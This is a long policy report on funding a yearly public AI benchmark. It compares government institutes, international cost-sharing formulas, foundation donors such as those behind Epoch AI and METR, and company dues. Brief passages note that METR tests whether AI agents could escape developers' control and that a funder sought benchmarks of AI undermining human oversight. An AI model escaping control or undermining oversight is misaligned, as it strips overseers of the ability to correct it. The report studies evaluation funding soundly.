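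Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the UK's AI Security Institute as a directorate of a government ministry that studies what advanced AI can do and develops ways to reduce the risks. Because the institute is part of a ministry, the government can redirect it without asking Parliament, and did so in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name. The institute publishes Inspect, a free software tool for running tests, and also funds outside work. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000. The fund can support at least 25 projects, but a single grant would not cover even the cheapest annual benchmark round.

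As officials describe them, neither mandate includes a yearly comparison for the public. The American one comes closer, because under the 2027 request the centre would lead US testing and assess the state of AI progress. The same request lists the "global adoption of American AI" among the aims and singles out Chinese models for analysis. The centre could pursue those aims and still measure every model honestly. But a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia would have good reason to ask who chose the tasks, and would probably trust a joint test by several institutes more than one run by the US centre alone.

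### A proposal for a national challenge office

In *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, Krier and Wang propose that the US government commission benchmarks through an office called TELOS, which would start inside an existing body such as NIST. TELOS would pay outside experts to build and maintain the tests, and would itself endorse the tests and host public leaderboards.

Krier and Wang argue that companies favour benchmarks that help sell products and academics favour ones they can publish, so important public problems go unmeasured. Their main example is drug trials. No single company has a reason to assemble the data needed to predict which drugs will fail, although everyone would gain from better predictions. TELOS could fund a shared dataset of past trials and test whether AI systems can forecast late-stage results from early data. Krier and Wang add that civil servants know things about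 power grids or supply chains that outside test writers don't, and that official backing would make developers take the scores seriously.

The pilot would last twelve months and cost $50 million: $5 million for each of five evaluations, and $25 million for about ten programme managers, workshops and outside experts. Krier and Wang justify the price of an evaluation by citing a benchmark that took 3,000 hours and cost "nearly $1 million in labor alone", or over $300 an hour. The same hours would cost about $300,000 at the $200,000 a year assumed in the worked budget, so $5 million looks generous for a first edition.

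The funding looks less generous for a yearly programme, since it would cover fewer than two rounds of even the cheapest version. The plan does not include a budget for renewal, and it measures success by results that would be visible within the first year, namely five evaluations commissioned, leading developers using them, and early progress on the scores. Uptake is also a risky target, because developers are most likely to adopt tests on which they expect to do well. TELOS would suit a government that wants to steer research towards neglected problems better than a ministry choosing between existing products, which needs the same comparison repeated each year.

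### When the grant ends between rounds

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), the contest that Krier and Wang hold up as a model, has faced this same uncertainty. Every two years, it tests how well software predicts the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became famous for its results there. In the 2024 round, more than 100 research groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets (CASP, 2026).

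CASP gets its held-out items free from laboratories that are about to publish a newly measured structure and let the contest use it first. Teams submit their predictions before the answer is public. Separate assessors score them, and nobody may compete in a category that they assess. As in TREC, the participants run their own systems. The remaining costs are modest. The US National Institutes of Health paid the University of California, Davis $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year, according to its grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

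The project period on that grant ended on 31 May 2025, ten months before registration opened for the 2026 round. The gap fell in the off year, when nobody was submitting predictions, but the organisers still needed to keep their software running and line up targets. They could not have postponed this work without losing targets, because a structure is useful as a test only until the laboratory publishes it.

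CASP held its 2026 round, and the prediction season had ended by September. Its website still names an NIH institute as sponsor, but it is unclear whether NIH renewed its support or another funder made up the shortfall. Two years of funding at the 2024 rate come to less than $1.3 million, a tiny sum for a government, and a reserve of that size would have kept the contest running from one round to the next.

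### Whether a law can protect the tester

The strongest argument for public money is that a government agency has no AI model to sell. The objections are that legislatures vote on funding each year, agencies' mandates change, and governments want domestic companies to win. Statistical offices have faced the same objections for decades, because governments pay for unemployment figures that can make them look bad. Many countries have responded by protecting these offices by law. In the UK, a 2007 act created a statistics authority that answers to Parliament instead of a minister, and official statisticians announce their release dates in advance.

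A similar law for a benchmark could fix the publication date, give the director a set term, and leave the choice of tasks to the evaluator. It could also require identical tests for domestic and foreign systems, and fund two or three rounds in advance so that a late budget would not cancel the next round. With a fixed publication date, an evaluator that went silent, as CAISI did, would be breaking the law, and Congress or a court could take up the breach.

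NIST's formal standing is not enough to guarantee its independence. *TREC*, a set of slides by Voorhees from around 2010, describes NIST as one of only two federal laboratories with their own authorisation, annual appropriation and presidentially appointed head. But the president who appoints the head also sends Congress the budget request, and none of these arrangements obliges the AI centre to publish.

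Even a stronger law offers limited protection. The US commissioner of labor statistics serves a four-year term, yet President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from the post in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. The next monthly report still came out on schedule, but a benchmark released once a year would have less routine to protect it, and a dismissal a few weeks before publication could delay a whole round.

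## Sharing the cost among countries

If several governments pay for a benchmark, a late budget or a dismissed director need not stop a round. The programme then depends on the agreement between the payers, especially on what happens when one of them leaves. Countries can share the cost in five main ways, which a programme can combine.

| How countries pay | Who can leave | What then stops |
|---|---|---|
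| Assessed contributions, which each member owes under an agreed formula | A member, usually after a notice period; the others may also suspend it | Nothing at once, but the budget shrinks or everyone else's bill rises |
| Participation fees for each round | Any country, between rounds | The leaver's own results; the rest share the overheads |
| Voluntary gifts, often earmarked for one purpose | The donor, when its pledge runs out | Whatever the gift paid for |
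| In-kind work by national institutes | An institute, as soon as its government needs the staff elsewhere | The languages, tasks or runs it handled |
| A lead country that pays for the secretariat | The lead country | Coordination, and perhaps the whole round |

In-kind work and a lead country are the easiest to arrange because no parliament has to approve a payment abroad, but they leave the programme with no money of its own.

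### What a country pays for PISA

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has tested 15-year-olds for 25 years in its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). A country that joins for the 2029 round pays the OECD €234,000 towards international overheads, in three yearly instalments of €78,000. That is 11% more than the €210,000 the OECD charged for 2023 to 2025. The country also pays its own domestic costs, which the OECD expects to be about €350,000, depending on local prices. Domestic costs therefore make up 60% of the total of about €584,000.

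Newcomers can also pay €192,000 for help with running the test and €220,000 for help with analysing the results. The OECD offers the help with analysis only if at least five countries sign up. A country that takes both pays almost €1 million in total, and the countries with the least experience of large surveys are the most likely to need both.

The OECD's *Participation Plan* describes an annual fee for members that combines a floor set by the PISA Governing Board with a flexible part that follows the OECD's rules for scaling contributions to national income. Non-members that join as "associates", such as Brazil, pay by the same formula. The prices of an optional financial literacy test give an idea of how much fees rise with national income. With 20 countries taking part, the OECD estimates that the smallest payers would owe about €50,000 each and the largest about €75,000. The largest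 member economy is hundreds of times the size of the smallest, yet it would pay only about 50% more. The main fee may rise more steeply than the price of this optional test.

A country that pays for PISA gets a seat on the board that sets the programme's priorities and standards, and scores for its own pupils. Countries keep paying for the scores, because a government that stays out learns nothing from PISA about its own schools. If it skips a round, it loses a point in its own trend, while other countries' results are unaffected. A testing programme can also lose participants for reasons unrelated to testing. The OECD's council suspended Russia and Belarus in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

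An AI benchmark could copy PISA's split between international and national costs, but this would save its central budget much less than it saves PISA's. Most of PISA's costs are national because pupils take the test in each country's classrooms. In the worked budget, translation and local checking made up 1% to 6% of the bill. To shift much of the cost to members, the programme would have to charge each one for the runs in its own language, which came to $1.5 million per language at $30 a run.

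Donors paid for part of PISA for Development, a version of PISA for poorer countries. According to the OECD's *Who pays for PISA-D*, Germany, Ireland, Norway and the United Kingdom gave money directly to the OECD for international costs. The World Bank paid for three background reports and for preparing each country for the test, and the Inter-American Development Bank funded workshops in Spanish. The OECD could have spread the loss of one government's contribution across the project, but if the World Bank had dropped out, countries would have lost their preparation, and money earmarked for the Spanish workshops could not have replaced it.

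### How Euro NCAP pays for crash tests

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings for buyers. It describes itself as a consortium of governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies. Euro NCAP's *Members* lists the German, British and Dutch transport ministries alongside the German motoring club ADAC. Members also help to govern the programme. For example, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, the British ministry has a seat on the board, which meets three times a year and approves new test protocols.

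Euro NCAP's members contribute by paying for tests. An older edition of its rules required each member to sponsor at least one car model a year. The rules for 2026, set out in *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), allow a member, a manufacturer or a third party to nominate a car, and whoever nominates it pays for the tests, assessment and publication. A member and a manufacturer can also jointly sponsor a car. A sponsor that withdraws may have to pay the costs so far and any cancellation fee from the laboratory.

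Euro NCAP decides how to obtain the cars it tests, which must match those on sale. It tests the best-selling version with standard safety equipment, so the sponsor can't choose a version that would score better. Parkers, a British motoring site, reports that Euro NCAP buys most of its test cars anonymously and that manufacturers provide some. The sponsor normally chooses the laboratory, but no make of car may go to the same laboratory more than three times in a row. An AI programme could also test anonymously by running a model through an ordinary customer account, which would make it harder for the developer to supply a special version.

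If a member leaves Euro NCAP, the cars it would have sponsored go untested unless someone else pays to test them, but other ratings are unaffected. If a manufacturer nominates a new model and then delays its rating, a member willing to pay may take over the sponsorship six months after the first cars are registered.

Sponsorship by model would be awkward for AI because some models cost far more to test than others. In the worked budget, testing one model takes 25,000 runs, which cost $50,000 at $2 a run and $750,000 at $30. A small country told to sponsor one model would sensibly choose one that is cheap to test, leaving the expensive ones to the richest members or to their own developers. A common budget for runs avoids this problem, but members then need a formula for setting their contributions.

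### A contribution formula for 20 countries

Suppose 20 countries share a budget of €10 million, half of it equally and half in proportion to GDP:

> Contribution = €5 million ÷ number of members + €5 million × the country's share of the group's GDP

Each country pays €250,000 towards the half that is split equally. A country with 20% of the group's GDP pays another €1 million, for a total of €1.25 million. A country with 1% pays another €50,000, for a total of €300,000. Increasing the part based on GDP lowers what small countries pay, but the programme then loses more if its largest member leaves.

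| How the €10 million is split | Country with 20% of GDP pays | Country with 1% of GDP pays | Budget left if the 20% country leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | €500,000 | €500,000 | €9.5 million |
| Half equally, half by GDP | €1.25 million | €300,000 | €8.75 million |
| All by GDP | €2 million | €100,000 | €8 million |

When the largest payer leaves, the remaining 19 can make up the difference or accept a smaller budget. Under the half-and-half rule, the budget would shrink by 12.5%, or €1.25 million. That is roughly the cost of testing one or two of the most expensive models, so the programme could continue by testing fewer systems. It could not easily cut spending on staff and security, which are fixed costs.

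If the 19 remaining countries keep the full €10 million budget, their bills rise unevenly. The equal part goes up from €250,000 to about €263,000. The GDP part goes up by a quarter, because the country that left had 20% of the group's GDP. The country with 1% of the original GDP now pays about €326,000, or 9% more. A country with 15% goes from €1 million to €1.2 million, or 20% more. The next-largest payer therefore gets the steepest rise just after the largest has shown that leaving is possible. A programme can soften this with a notice period of one full round and a reserve equal to its largest contribution, here €1.25 million.

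A group that includes the United States would depend more on a single member than the group in the example does. The international network of government AI institutes has ten members, and the US accounts for well over a third of their combined GDP. If they shared €10 million under the same rule, the US would owe more than €2.1 million.

### What governments already share in AI testing

That network launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that it changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that the UK became its coordinator. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They have run three joint tests, mostly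 by dividing the work among their own staff.

| | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, in the strand on data leaks and fraud |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and Australia each repeating one language | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for cybersecurity |
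| What they published | Scores for the named model | Scores for "Model A" and "Model B" | Scores under letters |

In the first test, three institutes ran the same model on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore measured 89.9% and the US 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on text length. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%. A single institute would probably have published its number without noticing the problem, so a shared programme should pay a second institute to repeat at least a sample of the runs.

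The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders of the second test, which examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. According to Vij, Chua and colleagues' *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the members together translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and each institute had people check the responses in the languages it knew. Each published result came from a single run, and most languages had few reviewers, as one would expect when nobody has a budget for repeats.

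The third test, of AI agents, spread the work more widely. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists translation and checking by six countries, and separate teams that analysed the records of the cybersecurity runs. The checking mattered because the two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of the cases. New test material was scarcer. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets with a total of 158 tasks before translation. Kenya wrote ten of them from scratch, and most of the others came from public benchmarks, which developers could already have seen.

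None of this is a public ranking. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested but concealed which scores belonged to which, because they were studying test methods and languages. The results therefore can't help a ministry choose between the two. Anonymity also spares the members a difficulty that a public ranking would create, since France took part in the test and Mistral is a French company.

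US staff helped lead the first test and ran its 14-language part, but the US, the network's largest economy, does not appear among the participants in the second or third. The network could manage without the US because Singapore was willing to take over the multilingual tests, but Singapore's government could reassign those staff at any time. After three tests in nine months, the members turned to writing guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) covers their July 2026 meeting in Seoul and announces more guidance, but no fourth test.

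Two members can also cooperate on their own. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits both countries' institutes to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Two governments can agree faster than ten, but the cooperation ends if either loses interest.

Unlike the network, the European Union has a common budget, to which member states contribute largely in proportion to their national income. In 2025 its AI Office put out a tender worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and manipulation. No member state can withdraw its share of such a contract without leaving the Union. The office also has technical staff, and it was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). But its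 contracts help it to supervise companies under European law, which doesn't require a yearly comparison for the public.

The OECD has come closer to a public measure of progress. Its *From PISA to AI* introduces the AI Capability Indicators, published as a beta version in June 2025. They rate AI on nine abilities, such as language and problem-solving, each on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 matching the full range of human ability. Thirty experts linked existing benchmark results to the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed the work. The OECD didn't have to run the models, but it depends on others to keep paying for the benchmarks it uses.

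The beta ratings covered systems released up to the end of 2024 and left out the newest reasoning models, so they were already out of date when they appeared. The OECD planned an update for early 2026 and was still working out a procedure for later ones. In that article it names no funder for the indicators, and it was looking for partners to help strengthen them. The indicators are not yet a yearly programme with a secure budget, although the OECD could adapt its existing formula for sharing PISA's costs.

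A year before the network existed, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a more ambitious plan in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. Their consortium would coordinate risk tests among AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators. They argued partly that a central body would make coordination simpler. With ten organisations in each of the three groups, there are 300 possible pairs across the groups, but only 30 connections if each organisation deals with the central body. They planned to consult, hold workshops and write a final proposal before asking for money. Developers would be members, which could make access to models easier but would also bring the companies under test into the organisation that tests them.

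### Free riders, vetoes and earmarked money

Each small member of the 20-country programme has a reason to let the others pay. If a country with 1% of the group's GDP leaves, it saves €300,000 and its ministries can still read the scores, while the programme's budget falls by only 3%. If ten such countries leave, the programme loses €3 million. PISA mostly avoids this problem because a country can't get its own pupils' scores without taking part.

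In November, nine governments and nine companies signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which would make results easier to share but does not settle who pays. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, and they recognised a role for the network in making results comparable. The declaration contains no budget or contribution formula, and a good repository would help every country, including those that never contribute to it.

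The programme can keep members by giving them a vote on subjects, training for their institute's staff, and tests in their own language, none of which outsiders get. The tests are probably the most attractive of these, but they can cost more than the member pays. In the worked budget, a €300,000 contribution covers the translation and the 50,000 extra runs for one more language only if a run costs less than about $6. If runs cost more, the programme could test fewer tasks in each extra language or charge a separate language fee, much as the OECD charges for PISA's optional tests.

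Large payers can gain too much influence over the benchmark. If the members decide everything by consensus, any of them can veto a subject or the release of a result. If they weight votes by contribution, the largest payer in the example holds 12.5% of the votes and can't block a simple majority alone, but it can still threaten to leave. The members could limit that threat by voting only on the budget and the broad subjects and leaving the tasks, scores and publication date to the evaluator.

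A government can also obstruct a test it doesn't pay for if the developers are on its territory. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relays a report that the Trump administration asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's institute before release, then reversed the request. The British AI minister said the institute was testing the latest models again. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). No contribution formula can prevent such obstruction, but a yearly benchmark of models already on the market is much less vulnerable to it because it doesn't need early access.

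Earmarking is a less visible way to steer a programme. When the network launched, it announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch. The amount announced for this one subject is about what the whole hypothetical programme costs in a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had this problem for decades. Assessed contributions, which members owe under a formula, have in recent years supplied less than a fifth of its budget. Most of the rest has been voluntary money that donors earmarked for specific purposes. In 2022 members agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps, aiming to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31. The United States, which owed 22% of the assessed total, left in January 2026. Its assessed share was less than 5% of the whole budget, so most of the money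 WHO lost was voluntary.

If a €10 million benchmark were funded in WHO's proportions, it could freely spend at most €2 million. Staff and security would take more than half of that. Donors would decide how most of the other money was spent, and they might well choose cybersecurity tests or tests in their own languages. Few would volunteer to pay for rerunning last year's leading model or rechecking an answer key, although the yearly comparison fails without both. Assessed money should therefore cover a whole basic round, including staff, new items and at least one run of every task on every model. Earmarked gifts can then add languages and subjects that the programme can drop the following year without breaking the comparison.

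## Donations from foundations and individuals

A foundation can pay for a benchmark without a parliamentary vote or a funding formula agreed among many ministries. Its staff read a proposal and recommend an amount, and a board or a wealthy founder approves it. The foundation can stop funding the benchmark just as easily, because it owes nothing once the agreed period ends.

### General support, project grants and prizes

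General support is the most useful grant for a yearly programme, since the evaluator may spend it on anything within its mission. A project grant pays for one named output, such as a new test. Donors like project grants because they can see what they bought, so general support usually has to pay for routine work such as rechecking an answer key.

Grants typically last one to three years, and funders decide on each renewal separately. An evaluator with a two-year grant has to start applying for the next one during its second annual round, before publishing that round's results.

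Some donors offer a matching pledge, adding a dollar for every dollar that others give, up to a limit. For the cheapest round in the worked budget, at $2.8 million, a foundation might promise to match up to $1.4 million. If the evaluator then raises only $500,000 elsewhere, the foundation adds $500,000 and the round is $1.8 million short. A match can attract new donors, but each dollar the evaluator fails to raise toward the $1.4 million also loses it a dollar from the foundation.

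Prizes bring a benchmark entrants and publicity, but the money goes to the people who solve its tasks. The evaluator still needs other funding to write tasks, run tests and pay staff. In 2025 ARC Prize offered $700,000 for reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within the contest's computing limits, and no team won it.

### One donor behind Epoch AI

Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Those with stated amounts total $50.1 million since June 2022, and Coefficient Giving gave about 96% of that.

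| Donor | Listed gifts to Epoch AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,846,000 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |

The 96% figure covers only large donations. It excludes smaller gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no published amount, and paid contracts of undisclosed value, including work for OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income must therefore be lower, but outsiders can't calculate by how much. The remaining donors are not fully separate, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes Tallinn's money. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

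Nearly all of Coefficient Giving's money came as general support. The exceptions were $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, enough to buy about six new problems at the $12,000 per problem estimated earlier. Across all the listed donors, gifts with a stated amount that were designated for a benchmark total only $270,000, so Epoch has to fund its benchmarks largely from general support and contracts.

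The large general grants were $2.0 million in June 2022, $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch doesn't state how long each was meant to last, so the drop in 2024 may not have been a cut. But an evaluator that had planned on another $6.9 million in 2024 would have been $2.8 million short, which is the cost of the cheapest round.

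If Coefficient Giving stopped, the other donors could not fill the gap. Since March 2023 they have together given about $600,000 a year, half of the staff and security cost in the worked budget. Epoch's grants, though, are a small share of Coefficient Giving's AI funding. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to distribute about $1 billion for AI work in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Epoch's three grants that year would be less than 3% of that amount.

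Epoch has a reserve and invests part of its funds, including in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. But a crash in technology shares would shrink the reserve and probably the fortunes of several of its donors at the same time.

### When FTX's grants stopped

A large donor can disappear quickly, as grantees of the FTX Future Fund learned in 2022. The fund, which distributed money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, opened in February and had committed more than $130 million by the end of June. In November its staff resigned as the exchange collapsed, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Organisations that had hired people because of those commitments had to find other money or cut back.

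Grantees that had already received FTX money could also lose it, because FTX's creditors had a claim to it. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited stranded grantees to apply for help. It also paused most new commitments in the affected fields while it reconsidered its standards, because many more organisations now wanted the same money. If an evaluator's two donors belong to the same small group of funders, losing one may therefore make the other less reliable.

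Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that work on AI risks remained "profoundly underfunded" and that more donors would make a stronger coalition. So far, Epoch has instead become slightly more dependent on Coefficient Giving, which supplied 94% of its listed funding before the October 2025 appeal and 97% afterwards, mostly because of one $22.7 million grant.

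A foundation's grantmaking depends on staff time as well as money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and its AI giving has grown substantially since. Yet its staff wrote in the post on grantmakers that they had closed a call for proposals because they lacked the people to run it alongside their search for new projects. A benchmark could wait months for a renewal because nobody has time to review it.

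### How a donor chooses the subject

A donor can shape what the public learns about AI without touching a single score, by deciding which tests to pay for. Coefficient Giving did this openly in a call for proposals that has since closed. For new benchmarks, it invited only tests of AI agents, and only on abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of billions of lives. It was most interested in four:

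- automating AI research
- mastering unfamiliar hostile environments
- undermining human oversight
- carrying out cyberattacks

Applicants could propose something else if they showed that a catastrophe would require it. Coefficient Giving also preferred a test of cyberattacks to a test of general coding skill, and wanted tasks hard enough that a world-class expert would need days to complete them.

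These criteria are sensible for someone worried about catastrophe, but they would exclude most of what a ministry or a bank wants to compare, such as accuracy in tax law or the quality of translation into Kiswahili. A private donor's choice of subject can also affect government testing. An earlier call, in 2023, had a wider scope, and the following year the British and American government institutes used two of the resulting benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

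General support gives the donor much less control of this kind. Epoch AI chooses its own questions and considers, for any paying partner, whether Epoch would keep full editorial independence over what it publishes. It still has to persuade the same donor at every renewal, so it may avoid subjects that don't interest the donor. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but Epoch's large output on mathematics and data centres doesn't appear narrowly focused on catastrophic risks.

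### What METR turns down

METR tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, and it deliberately relies on donations. Its first institutional-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, a donor group hosted by the nonprofit TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the group raised about $38 million for a joint effort by METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. Contributions made up 99.7% of METR's $13.6 million revenue in 2024, according to the tax filing data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR spent $8.2 million that year and ended it with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate if it was free to spend all of it.

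METR lists more donors than Epoch does. They include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and several pooled funds, but not Coefficient Giving. METR doesn't publish how much each donor gave, so readers can't tell whether a single one dominates. The UK's AI Security Institute also funds METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

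METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no compensation for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of its funding. The stricter rule closes a loophole, but it also excludes many people who understand the work and have become rich enough to support it.

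The refusal hurts METR most in hiring. METR needs people who could work for an AI developer, and it described growing its team as the central constraint on publishing more and better research. Fundraising limits that growth, given what AI companies now pay. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer on top. In the 2024 filing, salaries came to $4.1 million, about half of all spending. Doubling everyone's pay would have added another $4.1 million a year, before taxes and benefits, which METR would have had to raise from donors.

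METR can still recruit staff. Its *Progress Report* (2025) announced that Tom Cunningham, an economist who had most recently worked at OpenAI, had joined. The report also estimated that METR could usefully spend about $5 million in 2026 on each of three lines of research, or about $15 million in total, nearly twice what it spent in 2024.

METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it use their models for free. A public benchmark that refused developers' money but accepted free use of their models could still depend on developers to cover most of its costs. Donors can pay for the computing instead, as Coefficient Giving did with its $600,000 grant to Epoch. Epoch's attempts to solve the Erdős problems with GPT-6 Astra alone cost more than a third of that amount.

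### The same donors on both sides of the argument

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluation. If the campaigns succeed, the evaluators get more work, so the policy groups are in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Stricter rules on company money don't solve this problem. Leicht accepts that these shared funders kept the field going when no market would pay for tests of distant risks, but he worries that opponents of regulation can use the shared funding to dismiss the evidence along with the campaign.

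Leicht doesn't count the shared grants, so his essay can't show how common they are. The ICML study found a small set of repeat funders, which fits his account, but it traced funding for evaluations rather than campaigns. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also acknowledges that many team members work with, or have close personal ties to, organisations that benefit from its grants.

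The objection is weaker against Epoch than against METR. Epoch says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and ranking models on mathematics doesn't legally require anyone to buy more rankings. METR helped develop the safety policies that many developers have adopted, and it advises companies and governments on assessing risk, so it helps create demand for the kind of test it performs. It isn't paid for its assessments, but a larger role for them would make it easier to raise donations.

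Leicht's remedy is to turn evaluators into ordinary businesses that government institutes and civil society groups would hire. Apollo Research has partly done this, but its customers include developers. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges a market rate and refuses any fee that depends on the result. It also turns down other grants or investments from companies it tests, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. Charging fees makes Apollo less dependent on donors, but some of that money comes from the companies it evaluates.

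### Whether evaluators are independent of companies at all

A harsher critique, *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, argues that evaluators depend on developers whoever pays them, because the companies decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. The author reports that unnamed insiders feared losing access if they criticised a company in public. The essay also lists staff who have moved between developers and evaluators, including METR's chief executive, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

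The author advises ControlAI, a campaign group, and recommends it to donors as a better use of their money, so the essay is partly a bid for the same funds. One respondent defends the movement of staff, arguing that expertise is rare and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee. The respondent considers the fear of losing access a much better criticism. That seems right, because an evaluator without access can't test an unreleased model, whereas a former employer may or may not influence someone's judgement.

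METR's own account supports part of the charge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The agreements did not let the companies approve the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, and each could have its non-public information removed. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions.

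METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks 19 of them as partnerships. The three without company involvement all covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download. METR has some independence because it refuses the companies' money and has won the right to publish without their approval. For closed models, though, it controls less of its work than its donor list would suggest.

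A yearly benchmark of models already on sale avoids most of the access problem. However, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and a public benchmark would have trouble doing the same because its purpose is to compare them. Its donors would have to pay for the runs in full, so that a developer could not respond to a poor score by withdrawing free access.

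## Money that AI companies and investors give by choice

AI companies can outspend every donor in this field. They have practical reasons to pay for tests, since a respected score helps sell a model and a good outside test can reveal faults before customers find them. Companies and investors contribute money in four main ways.

| How the money arrives | What the payer gets | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
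| Membership dues | The right to submit results and help design the tests | A member doesn't renew |
| Sponsorship | Publicity, and a benchmark the company wants to exist | The sponsored work is finished |
| Commissioned tests and assessments | The test itself, or an outside view of the company's models | The contract ends |
| Investment and sales | Shares for investors, private tests and data for customers | Investors stop covering losses, or customers leave |

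### Membership dues at MLCommons

MLCommons is a consortium of more than 125 members, including technology companies and academic researchers. It runs AILuminate, which tests how chat models respond to dangerous requests, and MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models.

MLCommons sets its membership dues by company size, according to its *Get Involved* page. A company with at least 500 full-time employees pays $90,000 a year, plus a one-time $90,000 fee when it joins. A company with 10 to 499 employees pays $18,000 for each, and academics join free. MLCommons announced that these rates would rise on 1 June 2025, so a company joining now probably pays more.

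Companies that pay dues can help build the benchmarks, submit results, chair working groups and vote. A chipmaker can therefore help choose the tasks on which MLPerf will time its chips. Its rivals also vote, and they have good reason to oppose a rule that favours one company. Rivalry is a weaker safeguard when the members share an interest, such as leaving out a task on which all their products do badly.

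Academics can vote in MLCommons too, and most of them have no product to sell. Government bodies and nonprofits with ten or more employees usually join as observers, who pay the same dues as companies of their size but cannot vote. A large ministry would pay $90,000 a year as an observer, while a ten-person start-up gets a vote for $18,000. MLCommons lets organisations on US trade blacklists join but limits them to its open projects, which would be awkward for an international programme that wanted to include every country's developers on equal terms.

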